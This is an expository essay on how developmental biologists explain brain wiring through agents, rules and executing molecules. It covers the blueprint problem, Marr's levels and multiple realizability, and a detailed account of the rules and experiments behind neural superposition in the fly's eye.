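# Levels of explanation in complex systems: rules for agents and the mechanisms that carry them out

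## Agents, rules and executing molecules

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to predict from each part alone. Scientists describe such systems in two broad ways. They can list the parts and work out how each acts on the others, or state the rules that the system's active units follow and check whether those rules are enough to produce its behaviour. Developmental biologists, who study how an organism grows from a single cell, use both kinds of description, often for the same event, but disagree about how much each explains. Much of the disagreement concerns the wiring of the brain.

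A nerve cell, or neuron, sends its output along a fibre, the axon, and receives input through branching fibres, the dendrites. An axon and another cell's dendrite can form a synapse, a junction that passes signals from the first (presynaptic) cell to the second (postsynaptic) cell. During development, each axon grows behind a moving tip, the growth cone, which has to reach suitable partner cells. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons. The human genome, according to *Inverse expression of Ten3 and Lphn2 across the developing mouse brain* (2026), has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and fewer than 3,000 of these code for proteins on the cell surface, where two cells could recognise each other.

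Counting in bytes gives a similar result. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) estimates that a plain table of every connection in a mouse brain would take roughly 10 terabytes. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), the neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger put the genome at one gigabyte, about ten thousand times less. The paper points out that 10 terabytes is an overestimate, because a plain table has room for any pattern of connections and real brains are far more regular. A full list of connections would still not fit into a mammal's genome, but it would fit into the genome of a small enough animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and *A critique of pure learning* (2019) uses it as an example of an animal whose genome could specify every connection. Picking two neurons out of 302 takes about 17 bits, so the full list would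 take some 15 kilobytes, and the worm's genome holds about 25 megabytes.

### The blueprint problem

The shortage of genes does not by itself rule out a genetic label for every neuron, because genes work in combination. Thirty-seven surface proteins, each either present or absent, would be enough to give every neuron in the human brain its own label. In what biologists call a molecular code, combinations of surface molecules specify which cells connect. The idea goes back to Roger Sperry, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that molecular interactions direct the growth of the network, when most of his colleagues thought that some form of learning did. Later discoveries increased the number of possible labels by showing that cells can make many variants of a protein from one gene and can use the same protein at different times or in different amounts.

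Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, objected that a code of this kind leaves open what puts the right combination of proteins on the right growth cone at the right time. The blueprint problem is that if the instructions for doing so specify every connection, they are as complex as the wiring diagram they are supposed to explain, and need explaining themselves. They compare this to explaining the origin of life on Earth by saying that it arrived from another planet.

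Supporters of molecular codes reply that a growth cone makes a series of choices, each among a few options, rather than one choice among billions of partners, and that a single chemical gradient can steer thousands of axons at once. Hassan and Hiesinger call this the complexity reduction model. They grant that repetition saves information, but they say that the timetable of cues also needs an explanation, and that controlling the amount of one protein precisely in space and time is not obviously easier than controlling a combination of several. They also point out that repeated structures in the brain nearly always vary in their details, which one would not expect if each were a copy of an exact set of addresses.

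In 2009, physicians described a child who was born without a right brain hemisphere but saw almost normally. Maps of both halves of the visual field had developed in the remaining hemisphere. Axons with a fixed target in the missing hemisphere should have had nowhere to grow. But this is a single patient, and a graded chemical cue in the left hemisphere could perhaps have guided both sets of axons, so the case is stronger evidence against fixed targets than against guidance molecules in general.

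The same limit applies to the whole blueprint argument, which is good against a list of addresses but weaker against a compact program that generates a long list, since such a program could fit into a genome. But then the explanation would be the program, with the addresses as its product, which is close to what Hassan and Hiesinger want to conclude.

A few lines of computer code can draw an elaborate branching tree. With some random error added, the code draws a different tree each time, but all the trees fill roughly the same space. Similarly, no two Purkinje cells, which are large neurons of the cerebellum, have the same branches, even in genetically identical animals. A partly random process can also have a fixed result. In Notch signalling, a common way for neighbouring cells to influence each other's fate, the interaction between two daughter cells always produces one cell of type A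 and one of type B, but nobody can predict which cell will become which.

Hiesinger stressed in the Brain Inspired interview that describing what a brain needs in order to grow takes far less information than describing the finished brain, but that nobody can work out the finished brain from the shorter description without growing it. So a biologist can't tell whether a set of rules is sufficient just by reading it, and someone has to run the rules on a computer or in an embryo.

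### Agents, rules and what carries them out

An agent is a unit whose behaviour an account describes, such as a cell or a growth cone. A rule specifies what an agent does under given local conditions, without naming the mechanism. The executing molecules are the molecules whose interactions make agents follow the rule in a particular organism. A rule-level account explains an outcome in terms of agents and rules. Testing it means checking whether the rules are sufficient to produce the observed outcome.

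Flocking is the usual illustration. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite Craig Reynolds's 1987 rule that each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, and remark that nobody could find this rule by studying one bird. The bird is the agent, and its eyes, nerves and muscles are the mechanism that carries out the rule. A programmer can replace that mechanism with a few lines of code and still get a flock.

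Hassan and Hiesinger's 2015 essay separates developmental rules from the molecules that execute them, but puts little emphasis on agents. Hiesinger's book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) has sections on autonomous agents and on a "levels problem". The idea of agents that use a program-like set of rules to direct their own growth is older. *An instruction language for self-construction in the context of neural networks* takes it from a 1966 work by John von Neumann and Arthur Burks. The three-layer arrangement of agents, rules and executing molecules is a synthesis of these sources and should not be credited to the essay.

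### Two stop rules

In the essay, Hassan and Hiesinger use a small thought experiment to show what a rule-level account looks like. They imagine a piece of brain in which axon terminals grow next to one another while the dendrites of their future partners also grow. Synapses form with no selectivity at all, wherever an axon terminal touches a dendrite. The growing tips follow two rules.

- Stop on presynaptic-presynaptic contact. An axon terminal that touches a neighbouring axon terminal grows no further in that direction.
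- Stop on presynaptic-postsynaptic contact. An axon terminal and a dendrite that touch each other grow no further into each other's territory.

Under the first rule, terminals cannot enter one another's space, so each fills its own strip of tissue, and the strips form columns. Under the second, terminals and dendrites do not mix and meet only along a border. Synapses can form only in this narrow zone, which is a layer. Every synapse therefore has a definite column and layer, although no cell has selected a partner.

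Without the second rule, terminals and dendrites grow through each other, and synapses appear at every depth where they overlap. The layer disappears, but the columns remain because terminals still stop at their neighbours. If the first rule is removed instead, the terminals spread sideways into adjacent columns while the layer stays sharp. Each rule accounts for one feature of the pattern, and Hassan and Hiesinger never had to name a molecule. Any protein or mechanical obstacle that made growing tips stop at the right kind of contact would have been enough.

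This theoretical experiment, illustrated with schematic drawings, shows that two rules could be enough under favourable conditions. The terminals have to start side by side, each at the head of its own column, with the dendrites in reach. Some earlier process, which the two rules do not describe, must arrange that. The closest thing to a quantitative precedent in the essay is a 2012 study by Kazuto Fujishima and colleagues, who simulated the growth of a Purkinje cell's dendrites from random branching plus retraction on contact.

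Some evidence also supports the premise that neurons form synapses unselectively. Neurons that grow into the wrong region generally form synapses there, and an isolated neuron in a dish will form working synapses with itself. However, *Memory, modelling and Marr* (2015) considers the related principle that neurons make synapses at random wherever an axon comes close enough to a dendrite, and reports that such simple relationships do not seem to hold, since the wiring of the cortex is more structured. Both findings may be right if neurons can connect with almost anything but later processes remove some of the synapses and leave selective connections, in which case contact rules alone do not determine the final circuit.

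Hassan and Hiesinger themselves list cases where matching molecules look like the better explanation, including the teneurins, surface proteins that help pair neurons in the fly's olfactory system. They fit these cases into their theory by treating the matching as a final subprogram that decides among only a few remaining candidates. That may be right, but if every newly discovered molecular match becomes one more subprogram of the developmental algorithm, it is hard to see what discovery would count against the view that brains wire themselves by simple rules.

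### Executing a rule without revealing it

Hassan and Hiesinger's main claim about rules and molecular mechanisms is that a mechanism executes a rule but may not reveal it. A biochemist might find that two copies of a surface protein bind to each other and that the membranes carrying them then pull apart. This is a complete enough account of what the protein does, but it leaves open whether the protein keeps neighbouring cells apart, keeps the branches of one cell apart, or steers an axon away from a forbidden region. Their example is the insect protein Dscam1, which works by this kind of repulsion. Researchers learned that the rule it serves is self-avoidance only by observing whole cells.

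The claim affects how experiments should be designed. The most common experiment in the field is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what depends on it, usually made by disabling a gene. Researchers hope the resulting defect will reveal the function of the missing part and perhaps the rule behind it. But development compensates for losses, and one defect causes others, so the final anatomy of a mutant can be a poor guide to what went wrong first. Hassan and Hiesinger recommend narrower interventions, such as disabling a gene in a single growth cone and comparing it with identified normal neighbours. They think it is even better to watch growth cones live as they make their connections, which is how Hiesinger's group arrived at three rules for the wiring of the fly's eye.

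Hassan and Hiesinger say that one can state rules without molecular knowledge, but they concede that researchers discovered most of the known rules through experiments on molecules. These claims are compatible, because a rule need not mention the molecules that researchers studied to find it. Still, anyone who hopes to find rules without studying molecules has few precedents to follow.

### Size, explanation and Marr's three levels

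In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that levels of explanation, physical scale and the amount of detail a description leaves out are orthogonal. Sorting a system by size into molecules, cells and tissues therefore doesn't separate its rules from its mechanisms. For example, agents of different sizes can follow the same rule. In lateral inhibition, a unit that adopts a state prevents its neighbours from adopting it. Whole cells follow this rule when they settle their fates in an embryo, and in the developing fly brain, the axons of neurons that have already stopped dividing follow it when they space themselves out during wiring. A description can also stay at the scale of cells throughout and still be about mechanism, if it gives the forces by which one cell pulls on another.

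The best-known scheme of levels of explanation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who developed it partly with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. Its three levels are what a system computes and why, the algorithm and data representation it uses, and the hardware it runs on. Marr and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register, which performs addition. Its algorithm might add decimal numbers from the rightmost digit, carrying to the left, while binary numbers or Roman numerals would require other steps. The hardware might be gears or a silicon chip. Marr recommended starting from the top level, arguing that someone who wants to understand flight should study aerodynamics before the material of feathers.

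A developmental rule fits best in Marr's middle level. "Stop on contact", for example, is a step in a procedure and does not specify which molecules carry it out. Those molecules belong to the bottom level, and the outcome, synapses sorted into columns and layers, belongs roughly to the top level.

Marr's scheme fits developmental rules imperfectly. He was describing information processing, in which something inside the system stands for something else, as digits stand for sums of money. A growth cone that stops when it touches its neighbour need not represent anything, including the column it is helping to build. An algorithm in Marr's sense also belongs to the whole system, whereas a developmental rule belongs to one agent, and the column appears only when many agents follow the rule next to each other. Growth cones that follow their rules also change the tissue in which the next rule will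 operate, and eventually produce new hardware, while a cash register is the same machine after a sum as before it. Brette, in *The Brain, In Theory*, objects more generally that theories that borrow from engineering treat biology as mere "implementation", although no engineer planned a living organism.

One can apply Marr's levels either to the process that builds a network or to the finished network, which is another ambiguity that matters for both brains and machines. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, noticed that earlier researchers studying artificial networks had treated the training procedure as the algorithm and the choice of network design and software as the implementation. They say this analysis is useful but does not address what the trained network represents or which steps it carries out. Similarly, the two stop rules explain how a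 circuit comes to have columns and layers. What the circuit then does with a signal from the eye is a separate question with its own three levels.

### The same rule in different materials

Different mechanisms can carry out the same function or follow the same rule, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Gears and silicon can both add, for example, so knowing the hardware is not the same as knowing the function. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates", later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). In it he asks whether pain is a brain state. Claiming that every mental state is a brain state is a large commitment, because one counterexample would refute it. If a mammal and an octopus can share even one psychological state, and its physical and chemical basis differs between them, then the theory "has collapsed", in a passage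 reproduced in the course handout *Putnam on identity theory*.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into an argument about the sciences in general. A law of economics or psychology might have the form "all S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations", or S₁ → S₂. Reducing it to physics in the classical sense requires a physical law P₁ → P₂ and two bridge laws, S₁ ⇄ P₁ and S₂ ⇄ P₂, which tie each term of the higher science to a single physical kind. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. He accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some people pay with strings of wampum, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque, so a physical description that covered every case would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". No law of physics treats such a list as a kind, so there is no bridge law, yet Gresham's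 law could still be true. Fodor suspected that psychology stands in the same relation to neurology, since a nervous system may well reach one psychological end by many neurological means. He admitted that his reasons were not conclusive and that the question is empirical.

Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that the argument proves too much. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, and finds that they share some property. That is no reason to expect the property in nephrite, so the sample does not support a law about jade. Similarly, if human pain and octopus pain have nothing physical in common, there may be laws about each, but there is no reason to expect general laws about pain. Kim thus accepts varied realization but draws a conclusion that Putnam and Fodor would not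 have liked. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, also criticised their argument and derived a reductionist thesis from one of its premises.

Developmental rules show fairly concretely how far Kim's objection reaches. Hassan and Hiesinger note that different molecules can execute the same rule, as Dscam proteins in insects and protocadherins in vertebrates do for self-avoidance. Some consequences of a rule follow from geometry. If axon terminals stop when they touch, they will not overlap, whatever made them stop, so this inference holds even if the mechanisms are as mixed as the minerals called jade. Kim's objection does apply to other inferences. If the molecules are unrelated, finding that growth cones in a fly follow a rule is weak evidence that growth cones in a mouse do. Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour in a healthy embryo may also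 differ in speed, in how often they fail, or in how they respond to experimental damage.

### Terms for artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, written as numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. An automatic training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Activations are the values the units take, which change with each input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Together, weights and activations are the network's mechanism, as molecules are the cell's. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that, according to some researcher, produces a particular behaviour. Interpretability is the effort to explain in human terms why a network behaves as it does.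 Its mechanistic branch, in a description that Davies and Khakzar quote, tries to reverse-engineer networks much as a programmer might reverse-engineer compiled software.

Researchers in this field can read every weight and record every activation, which no neurobiologist can do with the molecules of a brain, but this access helps less than one might expect. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* for decades, yet it was not enough to explain how the worm behaves, as He and colleagues point out. Vilas and colleagues find a similar gap in work on language models, networks that learn from text to predict the next word. In many studies, researchers locate a component that affects some behaviour but do not say what the component does. Vilas and colleagues also discuss work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who showed that finding where a model stores a fact does not mean that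 one can effectively change the fact by editing that place. Hassan and Hiesinger describe much the same difficulty with disabled genes.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Testing whether the rules suffice requires running them from a stated starting point and comparing the result with the real system. A match shows only that the rules could be the right ones, since a different set may produce the same outcome. When the evidence fits several explanations equally well, this is called non-identifiability.

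Rules may or may not still hold when the mechanism changes, as in a different species with different proteins, or a network of the same design retrained to different weights. Finding the same outcome in both systems is not enough to show that the rules hold, because different rules can produce the same outcome, just as two cash registers can reach the same total by different methods of addition.

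The two stop rules make definite predictions about interventions. Removing the first should eliminate the columns but leave the layer, and removing the second should do the reverse. But an experimenter cannot delete a rule directly. She removes a protein or changes a weight, and to predict which rule this will disable and what else it will disturb, she needs to know something about the mechanism.

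## How the fly's eye is wired to its brain

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has compound eyes, each made of about 800 small eyes called ommatidia. Each ommatidium has a lens and eight light-sensitive cells, or photoreceptors, numbered R1 to R8. The axons of R1 to R6 end in the lamina, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the eye, while those of R7 and R8 grow past it to a deeper region. The lamina consists of small units called cartridges, in which photoreceptor axons form synapses with lamina neurons. There are about as many cartridges as ommatidia, and each cartridge processes signals from one point in the fly's field of view.

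Many insects have a simpler arrangement, in which the photoreceptors of an ommatidium share one light-catching rod. Horridge and Meinertzhagen's *The exact neural projection of the visual fields* reports that six of them send short axons to a single cartridge, so each ommatidium has its own cartridge. In a fly, the six rods are separate and point in slightly different directions. If all six axons from one ommatidium connected to the same neuron, the fly would see a blurred picture, according to *Self-Organization*, a summary by MATH+, a Berlin mathematics centre that took part in some of the later research.

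The fly avoids the blur by regrouping its axons. The six axons from an ommatidium arrive as a bundle, then separate and grow to six different cartridges nearby. In its cartridge, each axon joins five others from cells in neighbouring ommatidia that receive light from the same point. This arrangement, called neural superposition, pools the light that six cells collect from each point, so the eye becomes more sensitive without losing sharpness.

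About 4,800 axon endings (800 × 6) each have to reach the right cartridge. Within each cartridge, the six endings sit in a fixed order around the edge, with R1 next to R2, R2 next to R3 and so on. Nobody has found a use for this order, since all six axons carry the same information to the same neurons.

A table assigning each of 4,800 axons to one of 800 cartridges would take about 9.6 bits per axon, or less than 6 kilobytes in total. This is less than the worm *C. elegans* would need for a full list of its connections, so the size of the genome does not rule out a list of addresses. It is harder to explain how a growth cone could use its address, because it touches several cartridges on the way to its own.

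### Heels and fronts

Earlier researchers mostly studied dissected brains preserved at set ages, and had to infer how the growth cones had moved in between. For *The Developmental Rules of Neural Superposition in Drosophila*, Langen, Agi and colleagues (2015) filmed the growth cones in live pupae (the pupa is the stage between larva and adult) from 25 to 40 hours after the pupa had formed. They pointed a two-photon microscope through the eye and used films only from animals that went on to develop normally. They labelled a few scattered photoreceptors, so that single growth cones stood out from their neighbours, and traced each axon back to its cell body to identify its type, such as R1 or R2. The whole lamina turns and flattens during these hours, so they also had to subtract the movement of the tissue from the movement of the cells. They tracked 58 growth cones in total.

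The growth cones of R1, R3, R4 and R6 stretched into a shape with two ends instead of changing places as Langen and colleagues had expected. One end, which they call the heel, stayed where the axon had first arrived, while the other, the front, moved steadily away from it. R2 and R5 extended very little. Langen and colleagues derived three rules from the films and from simulations based on them.

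- The scaffolding rule. Axon bundles arrive in rows, and their heels settle in evenly spaced semicircles around the future target areas. The heels then keep their positions relative to one another until sorting is over.
- The extension rule. Each front grows away from its heel at a speed and a constant angle specific to its type, and fronts of the same type do so in step across the whole lamina.
- The stop rule. A front stops growing when it overlaps with a target area and with enough other fronts.

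R3 and R4, which have the farthest to go, start growing at 25 hours and continue for more than ten hours. R1 and R6 grow between about 30 and 37 hours. Fronts of the same type started at the same time and behaved alike wherever Langen and colleagues looked, which is surprising because bundles at one end of the lamina are older than those at the other.

Steven Altschuler, one of the senior researchers, said the team had found a level of description between the molecular instructions and the finished wiring that is "simple enough that you can literally write simple software code to implement it" (Weiler, 2015, *Three Simple Rules Govern Complex Brain Circuit in Fly*). He added that it is not obvious that every biological system has a simple underlying explanation.

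The software depends on measurements from the fly. Langen and colleagues gave it the heel positions from their images, along with the angles and speeds of the fronts. A front with the right starting point, direction and speed will reach the right cartridge if it stops at the right moment, so the simulation mainly tests the stop rule. The claim that three rules are sufficient holds only if something in the fly supplies the scaffold and the directions.

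### When to stop

Langen and colleagues thought it unlikely that a front stops without interacting with anything around it. This could happen if each cell had a built-in limit on its growth, or if a signal reached the whole lamina at once and halted every front. But the angles they measured had a standard deviation of around 10 degrees, and the scaffold was slightly bent in places, so fronts that didn't respond to their surroundings should often end up in the wrong spot.

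A front might also stop when it recognises its target. The lamina neurons that will become its synaptic partners are already in the target areas. But at 28 hours their branches form a mesh that covers most of the lamina, and an R3 growth cone overlaps with three to six clusters of these neurons, the nearest of which are the wrong ones.

To find out whether such a rule could still work, Langen and colleagues treated the sensitive part of each front as a disc. They measured the disc's radius, called the sensing radius, in units of the distance between the centres of neighbouring targets, which is 5.5 micrometres. A disc with a radius of 0.22 (about 1.2 micrometres) fitted inside more than 90% of the fronts they had filmed. One with a radius of 0.36 (2 micrometres) fitted inside 60–90% of them, and one with a radius of 0.5, as wide as a whole cartridge, fitted inside more than 30%.

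In the simulation, a front kept going until its overlap with a target was as deep as the sensing radius. Contact alone cannot be the signal to stop, because an R3 front touches wrong targets on its way even when its disc is small. If front and target are discs of equal size, the overlap reaches the required depth when their centres are one sensing radius apart. A front with a large sensing radius therefore stops farther from the centre of a target and is more likely to stop at one it should have passed.

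With a sensing radius of 0.22, the "target only" rule put every axon in the right cartridge. At 0.36, the R3 fronts stopped early at a wrong target. At 0.5, the overlap with surrounding targets was so great that none of the fronts got far. Langen and colleagues repeated the simulation with mathematically ideal angles instead of measured ones, and the rule failed in the same way, so measurement error did not cause the failure.

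The target-only rule could still hold if the part of the front that senses targets is much smaller than the front looks under the microscope, or if the fronts begin to sense targets only at about 35 hours, when they have already passed the wrong ones. Both are possible, so the simulation narrows the rule but doesn't refute it.

Stopping on overlap with other fronts worked much better. Langen and colleagues let a front stop only when it overlapped with a target and with a set number of other fronts, from none to five, and tried each version at sensing radii from 0.2 to 0.5. Requiring three or more other fronts made the rule more reliable at large radii than requiring the target alone. With four or five, the wiring was correct over nearly the whole range. The target was almost unnecessary, since a rule that ignored it and required overlap with at least four other fronts did nearly as well.

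This works because, although a front crosses others throughout its journey, the total overlap rises sharply only at the correct cartridge, where five others arrive from different sides. The front does not need to distinguish an R1 from an R5, because the scaffold and the angles ensure that the right ones are there. The six fronts of a bundle start out on top of one another, so overlap would have kept them from ever leaving if the rule had applied from the beginning. In the simulation, the rule therefore took effect shortly after growth began.

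Langen and colleagues then varied the angles at random by up to 10 degrees in either direction and ran each set of conditions 100 times. The overlap rules were still highly likely to produce perfect wiring at sensing radii above 0.3. They did best between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the size of real fronts.

That argument rests on reliability, but a fly need not use the most reliable rule. Several versions of the overlap rule also give the same wiring in most of the lamina, whether they include four or five other fronts, and with or without the target, which is a small example of non-identifiability. Langen and colleagues accept that their simulations of the main lamina do not exclude stopping on the target alone or stopping with no interaction. To decide between the rules, they needed a place where the results differ.

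### The test at the equator

A line called the equator divides the eye and the lamina behind it into upper and lower halves with mirror-image wiring. Six rows of cartridges along this line receive seven or eight axons instead of six. Some have an extra R3, and others have an extra R3 and an extra R4. A third kind has two each of R2, R3, R4 and R5, but no R1 or R6.

Langen and colleagues used the equator as a natural experiment. They thought the results of removing photoreceptors or lamina neurons would be hard to interpret, since losing either would disrupt the scaffold. At the equator, the targets keep their regular spacing, but a growing front meets a different set of fronts.

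Langen and colleagues first used it to test the extension rule. An R3 growth cone near the equator may have to pass through any of seven different neighbourhoods. If fronts from other bundles steered it or set its pace, it should grow differently in each. But the R3 and R4 growth cones at the equator had the same lengths and angles as those elsewhere, so they concluded that fronts from different bundles do not direct each other's growth.

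The stop rule also affects where wiring errors should occur. If fronts stop when they overlap, the extra fronts at the equator should sometimes meet one head-on and stop it too soon, so the fly should make more wiring errors there than elsewhere. If fronts respond only to their targets, errors should be no more common at the equator, because the targets are equally spaced there and elsewhere. The same is true if fronts stop without interacting.

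The evidence came from blowflies of the genus *Calliphora*, which have the same type of eye. Adrian Horridge and Ian Meinertzhagen published one study of the eye's wiring in 1970, and Meinertzhagen published another in 1972. Meinertzhagen (1971), in *The first and second neural projections of the insect eye*, describes following axons through consecutive thin slices of tissue set in plastic and stained with a blue dye. Of about 1,200 axons traced in the two published studies, none ended in a wrong cartridge in the main part of the lamina. At an equator, Meinertzhagen found 17 that did, all of which had grown in the right direction but stopped too early.

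These results had been in print for more than forty years when Langen and colleagues made their prediction, and their paper cites the studies throughout. The prediction is better called a retrodiction, meaning that a model accounts for facts already known. It is still some evidence for the model, because the blowfly errors were not among the measurements that went into the simulation. But a team that knows the answer can choose, even unintentionally, which consequence of a model to present as its test. A count of wiring errors in *Drosophila*, made after the prediction, would have been stronger evidence.

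The simulation used the angles, speeds and sizes of fruit fly growth cones, so using data from a blowfly assumes that its growth cones behaved in the same way. Whether they did cannot be determined from its adult wiring, and the two flies could even reach the same wiring by different rules.

Langen and colleagues describe the 17 errors as occurring at a "wild-type equator", meaning the equator of a genetically normal fly. But the title of Meinertzhagen's 1972 paper places them beneath a "dislocation" in the equator, which suggests that the pattern of the eye itself was misaligned there. If the scaffold below was also irregular, axons might have gone astray under any of the stop rules. All the errors were early stops, which favours the overlap rule, since a distorted scaffold would probably also send some axons too far or to one side. Still, Langen and colleagues do not say how many axons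 in the sample were at the equator, so the error rate there cannot be compared with the rate in the rest of the lamina.

The order of the axons within each cartridge gives some independent support. The simulation reproduced this order for ordinary cartridges and for all three kinds at the equator, although the rules did not specify it. Langen and colleagues suggest that a front keeps its place because its neighbours hold it between them. If so, the order is a by-product of how the axons sort themselves, and there is no need to look for its function in the adult fly. Here a rule-level account explains something that a complete wiring diagram would only record.

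This is weaker evidence for the overlap rule in particular. The simulation that produced the order used a sensing radius of 0.22 and required the target plus four other fronts. At that radius, the target-only rule also brings every axon to its cartridge. Langen and colleagues argue that it is hard to see how fronts could keep the same neighbours without sensing one another. This is plausible, but the argument does not show that the order disappears without that sensing.

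### What sets speed and direction

Langen and colleagues' extension rule assigns a speed and an angle to each type of photoreceptor. In *Analysis of growth cone extension in standardized coordinates highlights self-organization rules*, Ji, Wu and Altschuler (2021) tested this rule by changing a photoreceptor's type. They chose R3 and R4, which occupy mirror-image positions in the bundle but have targets that are not mirror images.

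Ji and colleagues found that in normal flies, R3 and R4 set off at symmetric angles, but R3 grows faster and reaches a more distant cartridge. R4 ends in a nearer one, which lies between R3's target and the mirror image of that target. They then used genetic changes that affected only scattered bundles to produce some bundles with two R3s and others with two R4s. In a bundle with two R3s, both grew at R3's speed. The altered cell still grew at R4's angle, so it often overshot R4's target and ended in the mirror image of R3's target. In a bundle with two R4s, both grew at R4's speed and ended in R4's usual target.

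The second change altered targets in 48 of 49 bundles, while having two R3s did so in only 15 of 36. Ji and colleagues also note that changing a cell's type may alter other things besides speed. But the experiment directly changed one part of the extension rule, and it led to a correction. The speed of these cells depends on their type, while their direction depends on where they sit in the bundle. In a normal fly, type and position always go together, so filming normal growth cones could not have separated their effects.

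An older experiment, published by Thomas Clandinin and Lawrence Zipursky in 2000, supports the same conclusion. When a single bundle is the wrong way round, its growth cones extend in the opposite directions. They also found that R1, R2, R5 and R6 need R3 and R4 to reach their targets, while R3 and R4 can reach theirs without the other four. Langen and colleagues could not say which of their three rules would explain this dependence, or whether a fourth would be needed.

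Biologists only partly understand what sets the direction of each growth cone. One idea is that growth cones in the same bundle push each other away. Ji and colleagues found that equal pushes from every cell would not produce the measured angles, but that the fit improved if R2 and R5 pushed much harder than R3 and R4. R2 and R5 carry about three times as much Flamingo, a surface protein that can cause repulsion between nerve fibres. Flamingo may therefore be responsible for the pushing, though the match between the amount of protein and the strength of the push is only a correlation.

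### Removing the targets

Two of the researchers behind the three rules, Egemen Agi and Robin Hiesinger, later worked with new colleagues to do the experiment that had seemed impractical in 2015. In *Axonal self-sorting without target guidance in Drosophila visual map formation* (Agi, Reifenstein and colleagues, 2024), they destroyed all the target neurons in the lamina. The axons still sorted themselves into the superposition pattern, but the pattern did not become stable. The same thing happened when the team left the targets in place but removed the adhesion to them.

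This result counts against the target-only rule. If contact with a lamina neuron stopped a front from growing, fronts without lamina neurons should grow past their destinations, and no pattern should form. The result fits the version of the overlap rule in which the target plays no part, which was only a theoretical possibility in 2015. It also fits a built-in limit on growth, which would not depend on the targets either. The evidence against a built-in limit still comes mainly from the equator and has the weaknesses described above.

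The experiment also divides the stop rule into two steps, arriving in the right place and staying there, and only the second requires the target. The 2015 simulation treated both as a single event, when a front stopped moving, so it could not have predicted a pattern that forms but does not last.

Agi and colleagues also proposed a source for the directions. A growth cone constantly extends and withdraws thin, finger-like protrusions called filopodia. The developing lamina has more than 30,000 filopodia at once, or six or seven for each growth cone. From faster and more detailed films, combined with simulations, Agi and colleagues concluded that these filopodia form a constantly changing meshwork that the growth cones grow through, rather than searching for targets as biologists have usually thought. Each growth cone adds its own filopodia to the mesh, and the mesh around it steers its growth.

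This changes the extension rule more than the others. In the 2015 model, the researchers measured the angle and entered it into the simulation. In the meshwork account, the angle results from interactions among the axons, so one could try to derive it. The earlier model is still a fair summary of what growth cones do in a normal pupa, but only the newer account gives a reason to expect that damage to the filopodia would send axons in the wrong direction.

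The two papers seem to disagree about whether growth cones guide one another. Langen and colleagues concluded from observations at the equator that fronts from different bundles do not steer each other, while Agi and colleagues say that steering comes from interactions among the axons. Both could be right if the steering depends on parts of the mesh that are the same everywhere, such as the filopodia around the heels. The heels form a regular grid across the equator too, and in 2015 Langen and colleagues allowed for contacts between them during extension. Disturbing the filopodia of heels and fronts separately could test this guess.

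MATH+ argues that this kind of self-organisation needs only a few local rules and withstands disturbances, so it may be a general principle of brain development. But the fly's lamina is an unusually favourable case, with 800 nearly identical units in a regular grid. The principle may not extend to circuits without such a grid, such as the fly's smell system, where surface proteins help to match particular partners.

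### Where the scaffold comes from

The scaffolding rule was the least explained of the three in 2015, when Langen and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how the heels came to be so precisely arranged. Kehribar, Wit and colleagues (2026) give part of the answer in *Selective adhesion preserves eye patterning as axonal retinotopy in the Drosophila brain*. They studied the step before sorting, when the axons first arrive from the eye.

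At this stage the map is retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. The usual explanation for such maps is that a gradient of some molecule across the target region determines where each axon settles. But fly photoreceptors can form a retinotopic map even when they grow into the wrong part of the brain, which would not be expected to have the right gradient. Kehribar and colleagues propose that the axons keep the order they had in the eye. They grow into the brain in a timed sequence and stick selectively to one another. Flamingo holds neighbouring bundles in place relative to each other. A second surface protein, Sidekick, preserves the arrangement of the six axons within each bundle.

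To test whether this would be enough, they simulated the axon terminals as soft bodies that adhere selectively and arrive in a wave. The simulation produced the retinotopic pattern. It also produced the shapes of the lamina neurons, which nobody had specified, as the spaces left between the axons. The columns and layers in the thought experiment with two stop rules arose in a similar way.

The new model explains much of what the 2015 model assumed. It shows how bundles could form in the right places, with their axons in the right arrangement, without help from the target. It also better explains the experiment by Agi and colleagues, since a scaffold that does not depend on lamina neurons should survive when those neurons are removed. But the model starts from the finished pattern of the eye, which the axons copy into the brain, so the order originates earlier, in the development of the eye.

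Joining the two models would be a stricter test. The sorting simulation starts from heel positions that Langen and colleagues measured. Starting it instead from the positions that the adhesion model produces would show whether those positions are good enough for the fronts to reach the right cartridges.

The protein Flamingo shows that biologists can know part of a mechanism without knowing the rule it carries out. They had known for years that Flamingo affects how these axons sort. Langen and colleagues thought that differences in Flamingo-based adhesion between heels probably set the angle of extension. Ji and colleagues suggested that it might work by repulsion within a bundle, while Kehribar and colleagues find that it holds bundles together by adhesion. The protein may do all of these things at different times. If so, disabling it throughout development could disturb both the scaffold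 and the directions of extension.

Other findings suggest that signals from the target do play some part in the scaffold. *Temporal and spatial order of photoreceptor and glia projections into optic lobe* attributes the position of axons along the lamina's upper–lower axis to a gradient of DWnt4, a signalling protein that cells in the lower lamina produce and photoreceptor axons detect. For the front–back axis, *Recognition of pre- and postsynaptic neurons via nephrin/NEPH1 homologs*, by Sugie, Umetsu and colleagues, reports that arriving axons induce their target cells to develop, and that these cells then recognise the axons and group with them.

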